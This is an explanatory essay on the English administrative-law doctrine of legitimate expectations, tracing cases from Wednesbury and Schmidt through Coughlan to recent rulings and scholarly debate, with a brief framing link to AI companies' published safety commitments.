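# Legitimate expectations: when public bodies are bound by their own promises, and what this suggests for AI safety commitments

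## Public promises and the courts before 1999

Legitimate expectation is a doctrine of administrative law, the law that governs how public bodies use their powers. It applies when a public body has promised something, or has done something the same way for years, and then acts differently. English judges developed the doctrine from the late 1960s, and the courts of the European Union have their own version. *The Europeanisation of the law on legitimate expectations* (Drabkin-Reiter, 2015) describes a legitimate expectation as a legal interest that a person can use to make part of the state act, or hold back from acting, where no other rule of law requires it. The person needs a clear ground for the belief, not just a hope, and a strong enough public interest can defeat the expectation, so it falls short of a right. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now raise a similar problem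 when they publish safety commitments and later revise them, and the law on public promises offers several worked-out answers to it.

### What judicial review can and cannot do

A public body is a person or organisation that holds power for public purposes, usually under an Act of Parliament, such as a minister, a local council or a regulator. In judicial review, a court examines whether such a body acted lawfully, not whether it chose the best policy. Most claims in England and Wales go to the Administrative Court, which is part of the High Court. Under the court rules, the test is whether the decision related to "the exercise of a public function", as quoted in the Law Society's Gazette article *What is judicial review and what is it for?* (2026). *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026* (2026), from the legal publisher Chambers, notes that even a private organisation can be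 subject to judicial review if it performs a public function on behalf of the State. An AI company that makes a commitment about its own models probably does not do that, so this law offers such companies ideas to borrow but does not bind them as it stands.

Judges can quash an unlawful decision, which strips it of legal effect, but they do not have to. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in a Northern Irish case that the Law Society's Gazette cites, that remedies are discretionary, and a judge may refuse one to a claimant who ignored a suitable alternative. Judges also will not replace a public body's decision with the one they think correct. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a short guide for the public, warns that even after a claimant wins, the body may be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

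The classic statement of how far judges must keep away from the merits of a decision is *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A council had licensed a cinema to open on Sundays on condition that it admit no children under fifteen, with or without an adult. The owners argued that the condition was unreasonable, at least for children whose parents came with them. The Court of Appeal ruled against them. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, said the owners were really asking the court to decide what was reasonable, when Parliament had given that decision to the council. Judges themselves might disagree about whether children should be in a cinema on a Sunday. A court could check that the council had considered what it had to consider and had ignored what was irrelevant. Beyond that, it could step in only if the decision was "so unreasonable that no reasonable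 authority could ever have come to it". Lord Greene's example, taken from an earlier judge, was a teacher dismissed because she had red hair.

Lawyers call this last test Wednesbury review, and it does little to help people when a public body breaks its promise to them. The body usually has some reason for changing its mind, such as a shortage of money or a new government policy, and almost any rational reason passes. The body may have to take its promise into account, but it decides how much weight to give it.

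### Promises and the rule against fettering discretion

People plan around what officials tell them. They buy a taxi, enrol on a course or give up a flat, and often cannot undo the decision when officials change their position. Officials benefit from this trust too, because policies work better when people believe announcements. But a public body holds its powers for everyone, including people who never heard the promise and may lose out if it is kept.

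English law has a rule against fettering discretion, which stops a public body from committing itself in advance to how it will use its powers. Lord Birkenhead said in 1926, in a passage that later judges quoted, that a body to which Parliament has entrusted powers for public purposes cannot give them up, by contract or in any other way that is incompatible with their proper use. The rule also limits policies. A 1919 case about the Port of London established that a body may adopt and announce a general policy, provided that it stays willing to listen to anyone who says their case is exceptional. Taken to its limit, the rule would make every official promise only a statement of present intentions.

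How seriously a promise conflicts with the rule depends on what the body promised. If a council writes to parents that it will hear their views before deciding whether to close a school, it has promised a procedure. If the law protects the parents' reliance on that letter, they have a procedural legitimate expectation. Hearing them may take some weeks, but the council can still close the school. If the council instead tells a family that their daughter will keep her free bus pass until she leaves school, it has promised a result. If the law protects that promise, the family has a substantive legitimate expectation, and a judge who enforces it prevents the council from spending the money on something else.

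Officials often promise people a particular result. In *R (on the application of HI) v Secretary of State* (2026), which the Upper Tribunal decided in September 2025, a Home Office representative withdrew a refusal of asylum the day before the appeal hearing and said that the department meant to grant asylum, subject to security checks. The department then reconsidered the claim and refused it. The Upper Tribunal held that such a statement is likely to create a substantive legitimate expectation, and that the department must justify going back on it. Forty years earlier, a lawyer would have hesitated to tell the same man that he was entitled to anything more than a fair hearing.

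### From Schmidt to the GCHQ case

The phrase "legitimate expectation" entered English law as an aside, in a case the claimants lost. *Schmidt & Anor v Secretary of State for Home Affairs* (1968, but usually dated to 1969, when the law reports published it) concerned two American students at the Hubbard College of Scientology in East Grinstead. The Home Office had a policy of admitting foreigners for full-time study at a recognised educational establishment. It had let both men in for a limited time, and they asked to stay longer. Before the Home Secretary replied, the Minister of Health told Parliament in July 1968 that the government considered Scientology socially harmful and would grant its foreign students no extensions. The Home Secretary then refused the two men and gave them until the end of September to leave. They sued on behalf of themselves and 50 others. Among other things, they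 argued that he had wrongly restricted his own discretion by adopting a blanket policy, and that he should have given them a hearing before refusing.

Lord Denning, who presided in the Court of Appeal, rejected both arguments. He held that the Home Secretary was free to have a general policy on Scientology. The right to a hearing depended on whether the person had some right or interest or, Lord Denning added, "some legitimate expectation, of which it would not be fair to deprive him" without a hearing. A foreigner whose permit the Home Secretary revoked early would have a legitimate expectation of staying for the rest of the permitted time, and ought to have a chance to put his case. These students, however, had already stayed for the full time their permits allowed. Lord Justice Widgery compared them to a tenant at the end of a three-month lease, whose landlord can refuse a renewal out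 of hand. The court therefore required nothing of the Home Secretary, but it suggested that someone with no legal right to a benefit might still be entitled to a hearing before losing it.

A few years later Lord Denning heard a case about an actual promise, which the Privy Council recounted in *Attorney General of Hong Kong v. Ng Yuen Shiu* (1983). Liverpool's council had for some years kept the number of licensed taxis at 300. In August 1971 a committee chairman publicly undertook that the number would not rise until Parliament had passed a private bill and the new law was in force, and the town clerk confirmed this in a letter to the associations of licence holders. By December the council had resolved to issue more licences. Lord Denning accepted that a council cannot contract out of its statutory duties, but denied that it could therefore give an undertaking "and break it as they please".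 He said it had to keep its promise so long as doing so was compatible with its public duty.

The council had promised a cap of 300 licences, but the court only required it to follow a procedure before exceeding that cap. The council could not issue extra licences until it had heard the licence holders and anyone else with an interest. After that, it could again decide the number itself.

The promise in *Ng Yuen Shiu* was procedural. The Privy Council in London, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, decided the case. In October 1980 the Hong Kong government ended its policy of letting illegal immigrants from China stay once they reached the urban areas. The change alarmed people of Chinese origin who had entered illegally from Macau, and on 28 October a group of them took a petition to Government House. A senior immigration official read out prepared answers to their questions. He told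 them that they would be interviewed and that the government could not guarantee they would not be removed, but that "Each case will be treated on its merits."

Ng had come from Macau and by then part-owned a small garment factory. He was not in the crowd, but he saw a television programme on the subject that evening. He reported to the authorities, and an officer interviewed and detained him. On 31 October the Director of Immigration ordered his removal. According to Ng, the officer let him only answer questions, so he could not explain that he was a partner in a business with several employees.

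The Privy Council assumed, without deciding, that an illegal immigrant has no general right to a hearing, so Ng won on the promise alone. Lord Fraser gave two reasons for holding an authority to what it has said about procedure. First, good administration requires the authority to act fairly and keep its promise, so long as that does not interfere with its statutory duty. Second, an authority that promises to hear people must have thought that hearing them would help it to decide fairly. If that is right, a promised hearing hardly fetters the authority's discretion, because the authority still makes the decision, with more information.

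The judges quashed the removal order but left the Director free to make a new one after a fair inquiry. One of the judges in Hong Kong had observed that the case could have been avoided if the interviewing officer had asked Ng whether he had anything to say about why he should stay.

The following year the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, extended the idea from express promises to settled practices. The case was *In re the Council of the Civil Service Unions and others* (1984, reported 1985), known as the GCHQ case after Government Communications Headquarters, the British signals intelligence agency. From 1947 the agency's staff could belong to national trade unions, and management consulted the unions before every important change in conditions of employment. Nobody had a legal right to be consulted, and the civil service's own code stated that the Crown could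 change conditions at any time. In December 1983 the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, issued an instruction barring the staff from national unions, and the government announced it in January without having consulted anyone.

Lord Fraser held that a legitimate expectation can come either from an express promise or from a regular practice that people can reasonably expect to continue. Thirty-six years of consultation amounted to such a practice, and in ordinary circumstances the government would have had to consult before it acted. The unions still lost, because of national security. Staff at the agency had taken industrial action seven times between 1979 and 1981, and the government argued that consultation risked setting off the disruption that the ban was supposed to prevent.

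The judges would not accept this without evidence that security had been the actual reason for not consulting. Once they had that evidence, they left ministers to judge what security required. The evidence was limited to a sworn statement from the Cabinet Secretary, in which he did not make the point explicitly. The unions' barrister called the argument an afterthought because the government had not put it to the first judge, who had ruled for the unions.

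### Whether a court could enforce the promised result

The speeches in the GCHQ case gave mixed guidance on whether the courts would protect promised results. Lord Diplock divided the grounds of judicial review into three: illegality, irrationality (his name for the Wednesbury test) and procedural impropriety. Where a decision takes away only a legitimate expectation, he said, procedural impropriety "will normally provide the only ground" for a challenge. On that view, a person can insist on a hearing but little else. But "normally" leaves room for exceptions, and Lord Diplock thought that English judges might one day adopt proportionality, a stricter test already used elsewhere in Europe. Lord Fraser wrote that a person may have a legitimate expectation of receiving the benefit itself and that the courts will protect it, though he insisted that the only issue before him was the fairness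 of the process.

*Stuck at a Crossroad?* (Young, 2021) describes two cases in which prisoners failed to hold the Home Secretary to an earlier policy. In *Findlay*, which the House of Lords decided at about the same time as the GCHQ case, the Home Secretary had tightened parole so that certain categories of offender would stay in prison until the last months of their sentences, or for at least 20 years of a life sentence. The judges held that prisoners who had hoped for earlier release under the old policy could legitimately expect only individual consideration under whatever lawful policy the Home Secretary chose to adopt. In *Hargreaves*, about a decade later, the Home Secretary had required prisoners to serve half of their sentences before home leave, whereas the old policy had let them apply after a third. The Court of Appeal gave much the same answer.

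The legal scholar Christopher Forsyth argued in 1988, as Young recounts, that English courts had occasionally protected promised results and should do so as a general rule. He traced the idea to a German principle that protects people's trust in the administration. In *Hamble Fisheries*, a 1995 dispute between a fishing company and the Ministry of Agriculture, the judge, Stephen Sedley, accepted that an expectation of a result could have legal force, but found that the ministry had good policy reasons for overriding the company's. Lord Justice Hirst called Sedley's approach "heresy" in *Hargreaves*.

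Courts had reason to hesitate over enforcing a promised result. A judge would have to decide that the promise outweighed the new policy, which looks very like the judgment on the merits that Lord Greene had refused to make about children in cinemas. The people who would lose out if the promise were kept are also usually not in court. But a hearing may do little for someone who has already acted on an assurance, since officials can listen carefully and then do what they had planned. If the Liverpool taxi owners had bought new cabs because of the 300 limit, a chance to address the committee would not have paid for them. The Court of Appeal did not settle the matter until 1999, in *Coughlan*, where a health authority had promised a group of patients a home for life.

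## The Coughlan ruling and the dispute over it

### A home for life

A road accident in 1971 left Pamela Coughlan quadriplegic, and she lived in hospital for many years afterwards. By 1993 the local health authority in Devon wanted to close Newcourt, the hospital where she was then a patient, and had to rehouse her and seven others with comparable disabilities. All eight agreed to move to Mardon House, a purpose-built unit in Exeter. The authority's general manager wrote to Coughlan with assurances about the care she would receive there for as long as she chose to stay. Young recounts that the authority later accepted that this letter and the other evidence amounted to a promise of a home for life, so the judges did not have to decide what the officials had meant.

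In 1998 the North and East Devon Health Authority decided to close Mardon House. It gave financial reasons, according to *Legitimate Expectation* (2001), an early comment on the case. It also decided that Coughlan no longer qualified for long-term care from the National Health Service (NHS), so the local council would have to look after her. NHS care is free, but a council can charge people according to their means. Coughlan went to court, and The Independent reported that she paid for most of the case with the £70,000 in damages she had received for her accident. She won in the High Court, and the health authority appealed.

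Much of the appeal was about who should provide and pay for nursing, which O'Hanlon (1999), in *Law Report 20 July 1999*, called the critical issue. On 16 July 1999 the Court of Appeal held that a council may sometimes provide nursing for a chronically ill person, if the nursing is incidental to the accommodation and of a kind one could expect a social services department to provide. Coughlan needed care of a wholly different order. The health authority had misread its statutory duties and used unlawful criteria for long-term care, so its decision was unlawful on two grounds unrelated to the promise. The judges could probably have decided the case on those grounds alone, but they added a third, which is the one public lawyers remember. They held that the authority had broken a clear promise without justification, and that this was unfair enough to be an abuse of power.

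The judges accepted the authority's new policy "without demur" and said they would pay the closest attention to the authority's own assessment, in a passage reproduced in the Legal Action Group (LAG) case note *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*. But they found that the authority had weighed the competing interests wrongly and that no overriding public interest justified moving Coughlan. According to a second LAG note, they also held that moving her in breach of the promise was incompatible with her right to respect for her home under the European Convention on Human Rights.

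Even so, the ruling did not guarantee that Mardon House would stay open for the rest of her life. The authority had not yet told her where she would go instead. The judges refused to say what they would decide if the authority offered her somewhere reasonably equivalent and then made a properly considered decision to close the home.

### Three possible outcomes

Lord Woolf, who delivered the judgment, set out in paragraph 57 what a court may do when a public body departs from a promise or an earlier policy.

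The court may decide that the body only had to consider the promise and could give it whatever weight it thought right. The judge then applies Wednesbury review, and the body usually wins unless it failed to consider the promise at all. Under this approach, Miss Coughlan's argument about the promise would probably have failed, because saving money is a rational reason to close an expensive unit.

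Alternatively, the court may find that the promise or practice gave people a legitimate expectation of a procedure, usually consultation. Lord Woolf's example was the interview promised to Ng Yuen Shiu in Hong Kong. In such cases the court requires the procedure unless the body had an overriding reason not to follow it, and the judges decide for themselves whether the reason is good enough.

Finally, where the body promised a benefit, the court may protect the benefit itself if going back on the promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. The judges decide this by weighing fairness to the person against the public interest behind the change of policy. They consider the authority's view of that balance, but they need not accept it just because it is rational. Lord Woolf said that earlier cases had already established this power, and he relied on disputes in which the Inland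 Revenue had told particular taxpayers how it would treat their affairs and then wanted to treat them differently.

Lord Woolf's court gave several reasons for protecting the benefit in Coughlan's case. The promise mattered a great deal to her. The authority had made it to only a few people, which gave it "the character of a contract", and those people had left Newcourt in return. Keeping such a promise also has a limited cost, whereas thousands of people may rely on a general policy. Finally, the judges thought the consequences for the authority of keeping its word were likely to be "financial only".

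That last reason is the weakest. Williams (2016), in *The Multiple Doctrines of Legitimate Expectations*, points out that many decisions by public authorities are about money, and that an authority has to find the money to keep a promise somewhere else. If a health authority keeps a costly unit open for eight people, other patients may wait longer for treatment. Williams argues that judges should compare the importance of the promise with the actual burden on everyone else, and should not treat a financial cost as a minor one, though she does not conclude that Coughlan should have lost.

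### Hamble Fisheries and Hargreaves

Lord Woolf's court also had to deal with an earlier Court of Appeal ruling that seemed to forbid what it wanted to do. In *Hamble Fisheries* (1995), a company had invested in fishing boats relying on the Ministry of Agriculture's licensing policy, which the ministry then tightened. The judge, Stephen Sedley, weighed fairness to the company against the new policy before ruling against the company.

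The Court of Appeal rejected that exercise as heresy in *Hargreaves* (1997), the home leave case, and held that a judge could review the substance of the new policy only on the Wednesbury test. The prisoners had also relied on a compact that each of them had signed, which set out what the prison would provide and how they would behave. The judges read it as an ordinary prisoner would and found that it offered home leave once prisoners became eligible, without saying when that would be.

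The Court of Appeal must normally follow its own earlier decisions, including *Hargreaves*. In *Coughlan* it therefore classed *Hargreaves* and *Findlay*, the earlier parole case, as cases where a public body only has to bear its old policy in mind. That left room for stronger protection where a body had made a specific promise. The judges also drew on an administrative law textbook by William Wade and Christopher Forsyth, who had long argued for this result. One of the three judges was Sedley, who had by then been promoted to the Court of Appeal.

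Young finds three ways to explain why the prisoners lost and Coughlan won. The prisoners may have had no legitimate expectation, since nobody had told them that the rules would stay the same. They may have had one that did not qualify for the stronger test, because it came from general guidelines and they had not relied on it to their detriment. Or the prisoners and Coughlan may both have had expectations of a benefit, but the courts reviewed the prisoners' cases less strictly.

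The choice between these explanations affects later claimants. If the prisoners had no expectation, then anyone who does have one can ask the court to weigh it against the new policy. If they had an expectation that received only light review, a claimant with a valid expectation may still lose if the public body has any rational reason for its new policy. The facts of *Hargreaves* fit the first explanation best, because the compact did not mention the date of leave. But Lord Woolf's wording allows for the others, and another judge warned soon afterwards in *Begbie* that his categories overlapped.

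### Why an official promise should bind

Lord Woolf's court justified its ruling in terms of fairness and abuse of power, but these ideas explain little about promises. *Do we need a theory of legitimate expectations?* (Tomlinson, 2020) collects other scholars' complaints about them. Judges want public bodies to act fairly in every case, so fairness cannot explain why a promise makes a special difference. The phrase "abuse of power" doesn't help a judge who is unsure whether closing a home would be one, so the judge has to reach the answer in some other way and apply the label afterwards. Lord Justice Laws made a similar complaint in 2005 and proposed a principle of good administration, under which public bodies should deal "straightforwardly and consistently with the public", but this principle is just as general.

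Forsyth bases his answer on trust, arguing that government works only if people can believe what officials tell them, and that without this trust it must choose between chaos and coercion. The events at Newcourt fit this argument well. The health authority emptied a hospital without resistance because eight patients believed what it told them. If it could then break its word for any rational reason, the next group of patients would be foolish to cooperate.

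Another legal scholar, Paul Reynolds, has a narrower version, which Tomlinson also describes. Reynolds thinks the law should protect a person's trust in a particular statement, not trust in government generally. In his view, once claimants show that the authority made a relevant statement and that they received it, the court should presume they trusted it unless the authority proves otherwise.

Tomlinson objects that people can expect something without trusting anyone. He imagines three housemates, one of whom has always washed up straight after cooking. The other two expect her to do it again, but only one of them trusts her, because the other has found her unreliable in different matters. If she leaves the dishes in the sink, the two seem to have the same complaint. He notes that Coughlan herself was nervous about the authority's promises. It would be odd if the law protected a trusting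 patient but not a wary one, especially when the wary patient's doubts proved correct.

This is a serious problem for Reynolds, because an authority could in principle defeat a claim by proving that the claimant had been sceptical. Forsyth has an easier reply. Laws against forgery protect trust in banknotes, whether or not a particular shopkeeper doubted a particular note. Similarly, a court could enforce official promises so that people in general have reason to believe them. But Reynolds avoided this broader version because almost any misconduct by officials damages public trust, so public trust does not single out broken promises much better than fairness does.

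Another explanation is based on the harm to the person who relied on the promise. In a 2000 book, Søren Schønberg suggested that an authority which leads someone to rely on it, and realises that they might, must either honour the expectation or compensate them for the loss. Williams summarises a similar debate among contract lawyers about private promises. Charles Fried thought that the promise itself creates the obligation. Patrick Atiyah replied that someone who is worse off because they acted on a promise surely has a better claim than someone who did nothing. Reliance cannot explain every English decision, however, because judges treat it as relevant but do not require it.

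Others rely on legal certainty, the idea that people should be able to know their legal position and plan accordingly. EU judges often link it with legitimate expectations. But legal certainty concerns rules that everyone can know, and keeping a promise to particular people may mean making an exception to those rules. French courts have refused to adopt the doctrine of legitimate expectations, which Reynolds attributes to their insistence on certainty in the law as a whole.

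Tomlinson concludes that nobody has found a single value that both fits the cases and helps judges decide them, and he doubts that anyone needs to. If scholars want a theory, he would accept one based on several values. He thinks their time would be better spent finding out how promises and expectations work inside public administration, which lawyers have studied much less than court judgments. He is probably right that no single value explains all the cases. It is less clear that judges can do without a theory, because a judge who has to balance trust, certainty and reliance against a budget needs some idea of which should give way.

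### Narrow and broad versions of the doctrine

In 2011, more than twenty years after urging the courts to protect promised benefits, Forsyth himself warned that the doctrine could become an "inchoate justification for judicial intervention". He wrote that the phrase "legitimate expectation" sounds so benign that nobody could be against it, and that a judge might use it to present a feeling that a decision was wrong as a legal argument. He wanted to reserve the stronger protection for cases like Coughlan's, in which a small group of people had received a promise that was close to a contract.

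Jason Varuhas, another legal scholar, takes the same narrow path, as Young calls it, and would have judges work through six questions:

1. Was the statement clear and unambiguous?
2. Did the authority make it to the claimant, or to a group that could reasonably rely on it?
3. Did the claimant rely on it?
4. Did the claimant suffer as a result?
5. Can the authority show that an overriding public interest entitled it to break its word?
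6. Should the court use its discretion to grant a remedy?

The claimant has to prove the first four points, and the authority has to prove the fifth. Coughlan could have met this test. She had a clear assurance, and she had given up her place at Newcourt because of it. The prisoner in *Hargreaves* would have failed on the first point.

Paul Daly takes a broad approach. He sees one pattern in all the cases, in which an official act gives someone an interest that the law can recognise and a later official act defeats it. Whether the court should step in then depends on several values, including good administration and respect for people's ability to run their own lives. No value always comes first, so judges must weigh them on the facts of each case, while taking care not to replace the government's policy choices with their own.

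Young thinks English law needs both paths. With clear rules, officials know when they are committing themselves, and everyone who meets the conditions is treated alike. But rules also leave some people without protection. In *Mandalia*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015, the Home Office had a policy of asking visa applicants for missing evidence before it refused them. It did not follow the policy with one applicant, who could not have relied on it because he had never heard of it. He would therefore fail the narrow test, even though the Home Office had treated him badly for no good reason.

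Varuhas would leave such a case to other grounds of judicial review, and the Supreme Court did decide *Mandalia* on a separate principle, that public bodies must apply their policies consistently unless they have a good reason not to. Young accepts that the result may often be the same either way, but she doubts that another ground will always be available. The judges had to develop the principle in *Mandalia* before anyone could rely on it, and they did so by reasoning from general values, as Daly recommends.

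Williams would solve the problem by splitting the doctrine into what she sees as three different kinds of claim. The first involves promises that are almost contracts, in which an authority persuades people to do something they would rather not do and then breaks its side of the bargain. The second concerns how an authority runs and changes its policies. In the third, the claimant may never have expected anything, and the real complaint is that the authority treated someone else in the same position better.

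Williams argues that if the promise in *Coughlan* was almost a contract, reliance should matter more than it does now. She would not make claimants prove reliance, because it often consists of not doing something, such as not objecting to a move, which is hard to prove. Instead, the authority could defeat the claim by showing that the person would have acted the same way without the promise. She also thinks courts could learn from how contract law treats promises made for nothing in return. In *Bibi*, a council promised housing to homeless families while mistaken about its duties. The court only required the council to take the promise into account, and she thinks that was enough.

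Ahmed and Perry (2014), in *The Coherence of the Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations*, argue against splitting the doctrine in this way. On their account, promises, practices and policies all involve a rule that binds the public body. A policy is a rule, a promise makes a rule apply, and a practice can become a rule when officials treat it as the standard they should follow. People have a legitimate expectation, whatever they believe, when such a rule requires the body to act in a certain way.

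The 2005 case *Rashid* is hard to explain if legitimate expectations rest on trust or reliance. The Home Office refused asylum to an Iraqi Kurd because he could move to the Kurdish autonomous zone. It had an unpublicised policy against refusing people on that ground, but the man did not know about it. The Court of Appeal still held that the Home Office had defeated his legitimate expectation. Ahmed and Perry can explain this because, on their account, the policy bound the Home Office whether he knew of it or not. Williams would say that the man's complaint was really about unequal treatment.

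But Ahmed and Perry separate whether someone has a legitimate expectation from whether a court should protect it. A judge can use their rules to find that the health authority had a duty to Coughlan, but not to decide how much money it must be about to lose before it can close her home. For that, it seems more useful to consider how closely the promise to her resembled a contract.

### Whether judges end up making policy

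Many critics of *Coughlan* object less to its theory than to judges making the decision instead of public bodies. Lord Greene's concern about judges deciding the merits has some force here, because a health authority has to share a limited budget among everyone in its area. In 2004, Philip Sales and Karen Steyn questioned on similar grounds whether the Court of Appeal had decided the case correctly.

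Part of the answer is that the judges took over little of the authority's role. They did not tell it how to organise long-term care, and they left it free to return with an offer of equivalent accommodation. They objected to how it had treated a few people to whom it had made a promise. That makes the interference smaller, though the authority still had to pay for a unit it wanted to close.

Williams has a better answer: the authority made the policy choice itself when it gave the promise, and the court only holds it to that choice. An authority that wants people to do something can offer them a commitment and accept being bound by it, as anyone does who signs a contract. If it does not want to be bound, it can refuse to promise, though it may then have to manage without their cooperation. This is persuasive in *Coughlan*, because the authority had already benefited from the residents' move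 out of Newcourt. It is less persuasive where one generation of officials makes a generous promise and leaves its successors, and the patients who depend on them, to bear the burden.

The doctrine may also lead officials to promise less. Michael Kerry predicted in 1986 that public authorities would respond to it by avoiding statements that could create expectations. That would be a loss for people who need to know how an authority will treat them. Williams replies that authorities need people to believe them, and that people will stop doing so if courts too readily let authorities break their promises.

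Her example comes from Hong Kong, where many people were going to court over the right to live in the territory. The government sent postcards to people who had applied for judicial review, asking them to take no further action and promising to abide by the result of a test case. It made similar announcements in the media. When it lost the test case, it obtained a contrary interpretation of the law from a committee of China's legislature. In *Ng Siu Tung* (2002), Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal protected people who had received the postcards but not those who had only believed the announcements. The government did not have to keep its promise to the second group, but Williams points out that anyone who hears such an announcement in future has good reason to ignore it and go to court.

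Young responds to the related charge that judges who weigh values are simply following their intuitions. Varuhas hopes that fixed rules would prevent this. Young replies that judges made those rules too, and that critics could have called *Coughlan* judicial activism in 1999, though judges can now apply it as settled law. Judges who argue from principle also have to find support for their principles in earlier cases, so the two approaches differ in degree. Fixed rules do make it easier for an authority to predict when it will lose, and Young admits that her approach gives up some of that certainty.

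Courts could reduce the conflict by changing the remedy. In contract law, a judge usually orders the party who broke a promise to pay damages rather than perform it. Williams suggests that courts might explore the same approach for promises like the one to Coughlan, so that the authority could carry out its new policy and compensate the people it had let down. This might work well for a taxi owner who had bought a cab. It would suit Coughlan less, because she wanted to stay in her home, and paying for an equivalent one might cost as much as keeping Mardon House open. Claimants would also still have to show that the authority had made a clear promise. The authority in Coughlan's case admitted that it had, but most public bodies dispute it.

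## Which official statements count as promises

When a public body denies that it made a promise, judges start from a test that Lord Justice Bingham set out in *MFK Underwriting*, reported in 1990. The claimants complained that the Inland Revenue, then the tax authority, had changed its practice in breach of a legitimate expectation. The case digest *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn* quotes Bingham's central point, that people can base an expectation only on a promise that is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". He derived this from fairness, reasoning that if a private body would be in breach of contract for breaking its word, a public authority should generally be in no better position. But he added that fairness is "not a one-way street", and that an authority is as entitled to fair and open dealing as the citizen is.

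The claimant must prove that the statement met this standard. Judges also ask whether relying on the statement was reasonable, which depends partly on who made it and what they had the power to offer.

### How the audience would understand the words

Judges ask how the people who received a statement could reasonably have understood it, as the Privy Council did in *Paponette*, a case from Trinidad and Tobago. In tax cases, they ask how an "ordinarily sophisticated taxpayer" would understand it. Maugham writes in *What can you legitimately expect* that this viewpoint is extremely important in practice because it determines a statement's meaning and weight.

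This worked against the claimants in a dispute about IR20, a Revenue booklet that explained when someone who had gone abroad stopped being resident in the UK for tax purposes. Several taxpayers, including a Mr Gaines-Cooper, argued that its definition was more generous than the ordinary law's, or that the Revenue had for years read it generously. The Supreme Court accepted that they could expect the Revenue to follow its own guidance and established practice, as Tax Journal's *Gaines Cooper decision* reports. But it held that an ordinarily sophisticated taxpayer who read the whole booklet would have understood that he had to consider his full circumstances, so the claimants could not rely on the helpful paragraphs alone. They lost by four judges to one, according to UKSC Blog's *R (Davies & Anor) v The Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue* (2011).

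The same approach helped the claimant in the High Court's *FD v SSHD* (2025). FD, a Jamaican man who first came to the UK in 1993, had held indefinite leave to remain, permission to live in the country without a time limit. He lost it in 2017, when the Home Office made a deportation order against him after a serious criminal conviction. In December 2024 the department emailed him to say that he had indefinite leave to remain, that any immigration bail would end automatically, and that he would lose his status only if he stayed abroad for two years or more. His electronic visa described him as "settled". In September 2025 he flew to Turkey for a five-day break, and the Home Office refused to let the airline bring him back. By the time of the hearing he was sleeping on the streets there.

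The email was a mistake. A caseworker had seen the word "aborted" next to the deportation entry on the department's computer system and assumed that the order had been revoked, when the word referred only to an administrative task. The Home Office argued that FD had dealt with immigration law for so long that he should have spotted the error, and that the email did not look official enough to create an expectation. Mr Justice Constable rejected both arguments. The email was unqualified, and any reasonable recipient could believe it. FD had no legal right to indefinite leave when the email arrived, but the judge held that he had a legitimate expectation of being allowed to return, and that the Home Office had unlawfully defeated it.

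A department can therefore bind itself without intending to, if its words are clear enough. That seems right, since people who receive an official message cannot see the computer records behind it.

### Who made the promise, and to whom

Spoken promises are harder to prove. In *Grantchester*, which the High Court decided in April 2025, a parish council said that a politician had made it a promise at an unminuted meeting. The Greater Cambridge Partnership, a joint committee of local councils, was planning a network of paths to link villages with Cambridge, including one through Grantchester. In October 2022 the parish councillors met Bridget Smith, the leader of South Cambridgeshire District Council and a member of the partnership's board. They later claimed she had committed the partnership not to use that route if residents opposed it. She and the partnership's head of transport denied this.

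Judges in judicial review usually work from documents, but in this case Mrs Justice Lieven heard five witnesses under cross-examination. Streeten and Feeney, who describe the evidence in *Cross-examination in judicial review*, had both worked on the partnership's side, Streeten as its barrister. The parish council's witnesses accepted that nobody had used the word "veto" at the meeting. In the email they sent closest to the event, they had asked only for a fresh consultation. The vice-chair realised how important Smith's words were while talking to the chair in the car on the way home. Smith remembered little, but thought she might have said that the village's views would be respected, meaning that the partnership would take them into account. The judge found a strong element of "confirmation bias" in the parish council's evidence and concluded that there had been no promise.

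She also found it unlikely that Smith, an experienced councillor, would have made a promise that she knew she had no power to make. Dobson, who writes on local government law, notes that the other members of the board came from different councils. The parish council knew how the board was made up, so even if Smith had given a clear commitment, it could not reasonably have believed that the commitment bound the partnership. Coughlan, by comparison, had a letter from the health authority's general manager about a home that the authority controlled.

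The judge said that the clarity required depends on what is at stake. The parish council wanted to control the route itself, not just to be consulted about it, so a promise would have had to be particularly clear.

Moffett writes in *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* that a public body's promise creates no enforceable expectation if it conflicts with the body's statutory duty or, unless human rights are involved, if the body has no legal power to keep it. This is true even when the official who made the promise had full authority to speak for the body. Otherwise officials could use promises to give themselves powers that Parliament had withheld. But the rule can be harsh on someone who could not have known the limits of an official's powers, and judges have criticised it. Moffett thought in 2008 that they might reconsider it, but Mrs Justice Lieven restated the part about statutory duty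 in *Grantchester*, according to 11KBW's *Substantive legitimate expectation*.

A public body can normally rely on the exception for statutory duties only if a statute requires it to break the promise. If the statute gives the body a choice, as the health authority had about keeping Mardon House open, the body has to justify its decision in some other way.

The promise must also be addressed to the claimant or to a group, even a large one, that includes the claimant. Maitland Chambers' *R (Cameron) v HMRC* summarises a tax case in which the court accepted that a clear published statement could create an expectation among taxpayers about how the Revenue would tax them. But Mr Justice Constable said in *FD* that someone who relies on a statement to the public at large may face "a steeper climb".

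### Policies and settled practices

Public bodies mostly publish policies, and people naturally assume these will continue. The leading case on whether the law protects that assumption is the Court of Appeal's *R (Niazi) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), which lawyers usually call *Bhatt Murphy* after a firm of solicitors that took part.

Home Secretaries had made occasional payments to victims of miscarriages of justice since at least 1905. From 1988 a statute required compensation in some cases, and a discretionary scheme covered others, such as people who had spent time in custody because of a serious failure by the police. On 19 April 2006 the Home Secretary withdrew the discretionary scheme with immediate effect, except for applications already received. On the same day the official who assessed compensation cut the rates at which he reimbursed applicants' legal costs,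 which had been about three to five times higher.

Three people who had instructed solicitors but not yet applied went to court, as did six firms that specialised in these claims. They said the government should have given them notice, consulted them or made more generous transitional arrangements. They also relied on a Cabinet Office code of practice on consultation. Both groups lost. The code only governed how departments should consult when they chose to, and nobody had promised a consultation before these schemes changed.

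Lord Justice Laws explained that a policy with no end date will ordinarily continue until there are rational grounds for ending it. Everyone knows this, so no one can infer from a policy's existence alone how long it will last. In a passage quoted in the case digest *Regina (Niazi) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, he said that people can claim the continued benefit of a policy only if the public body has given "a specific undertaking directed at a particular individual or group" that the policy will continue.

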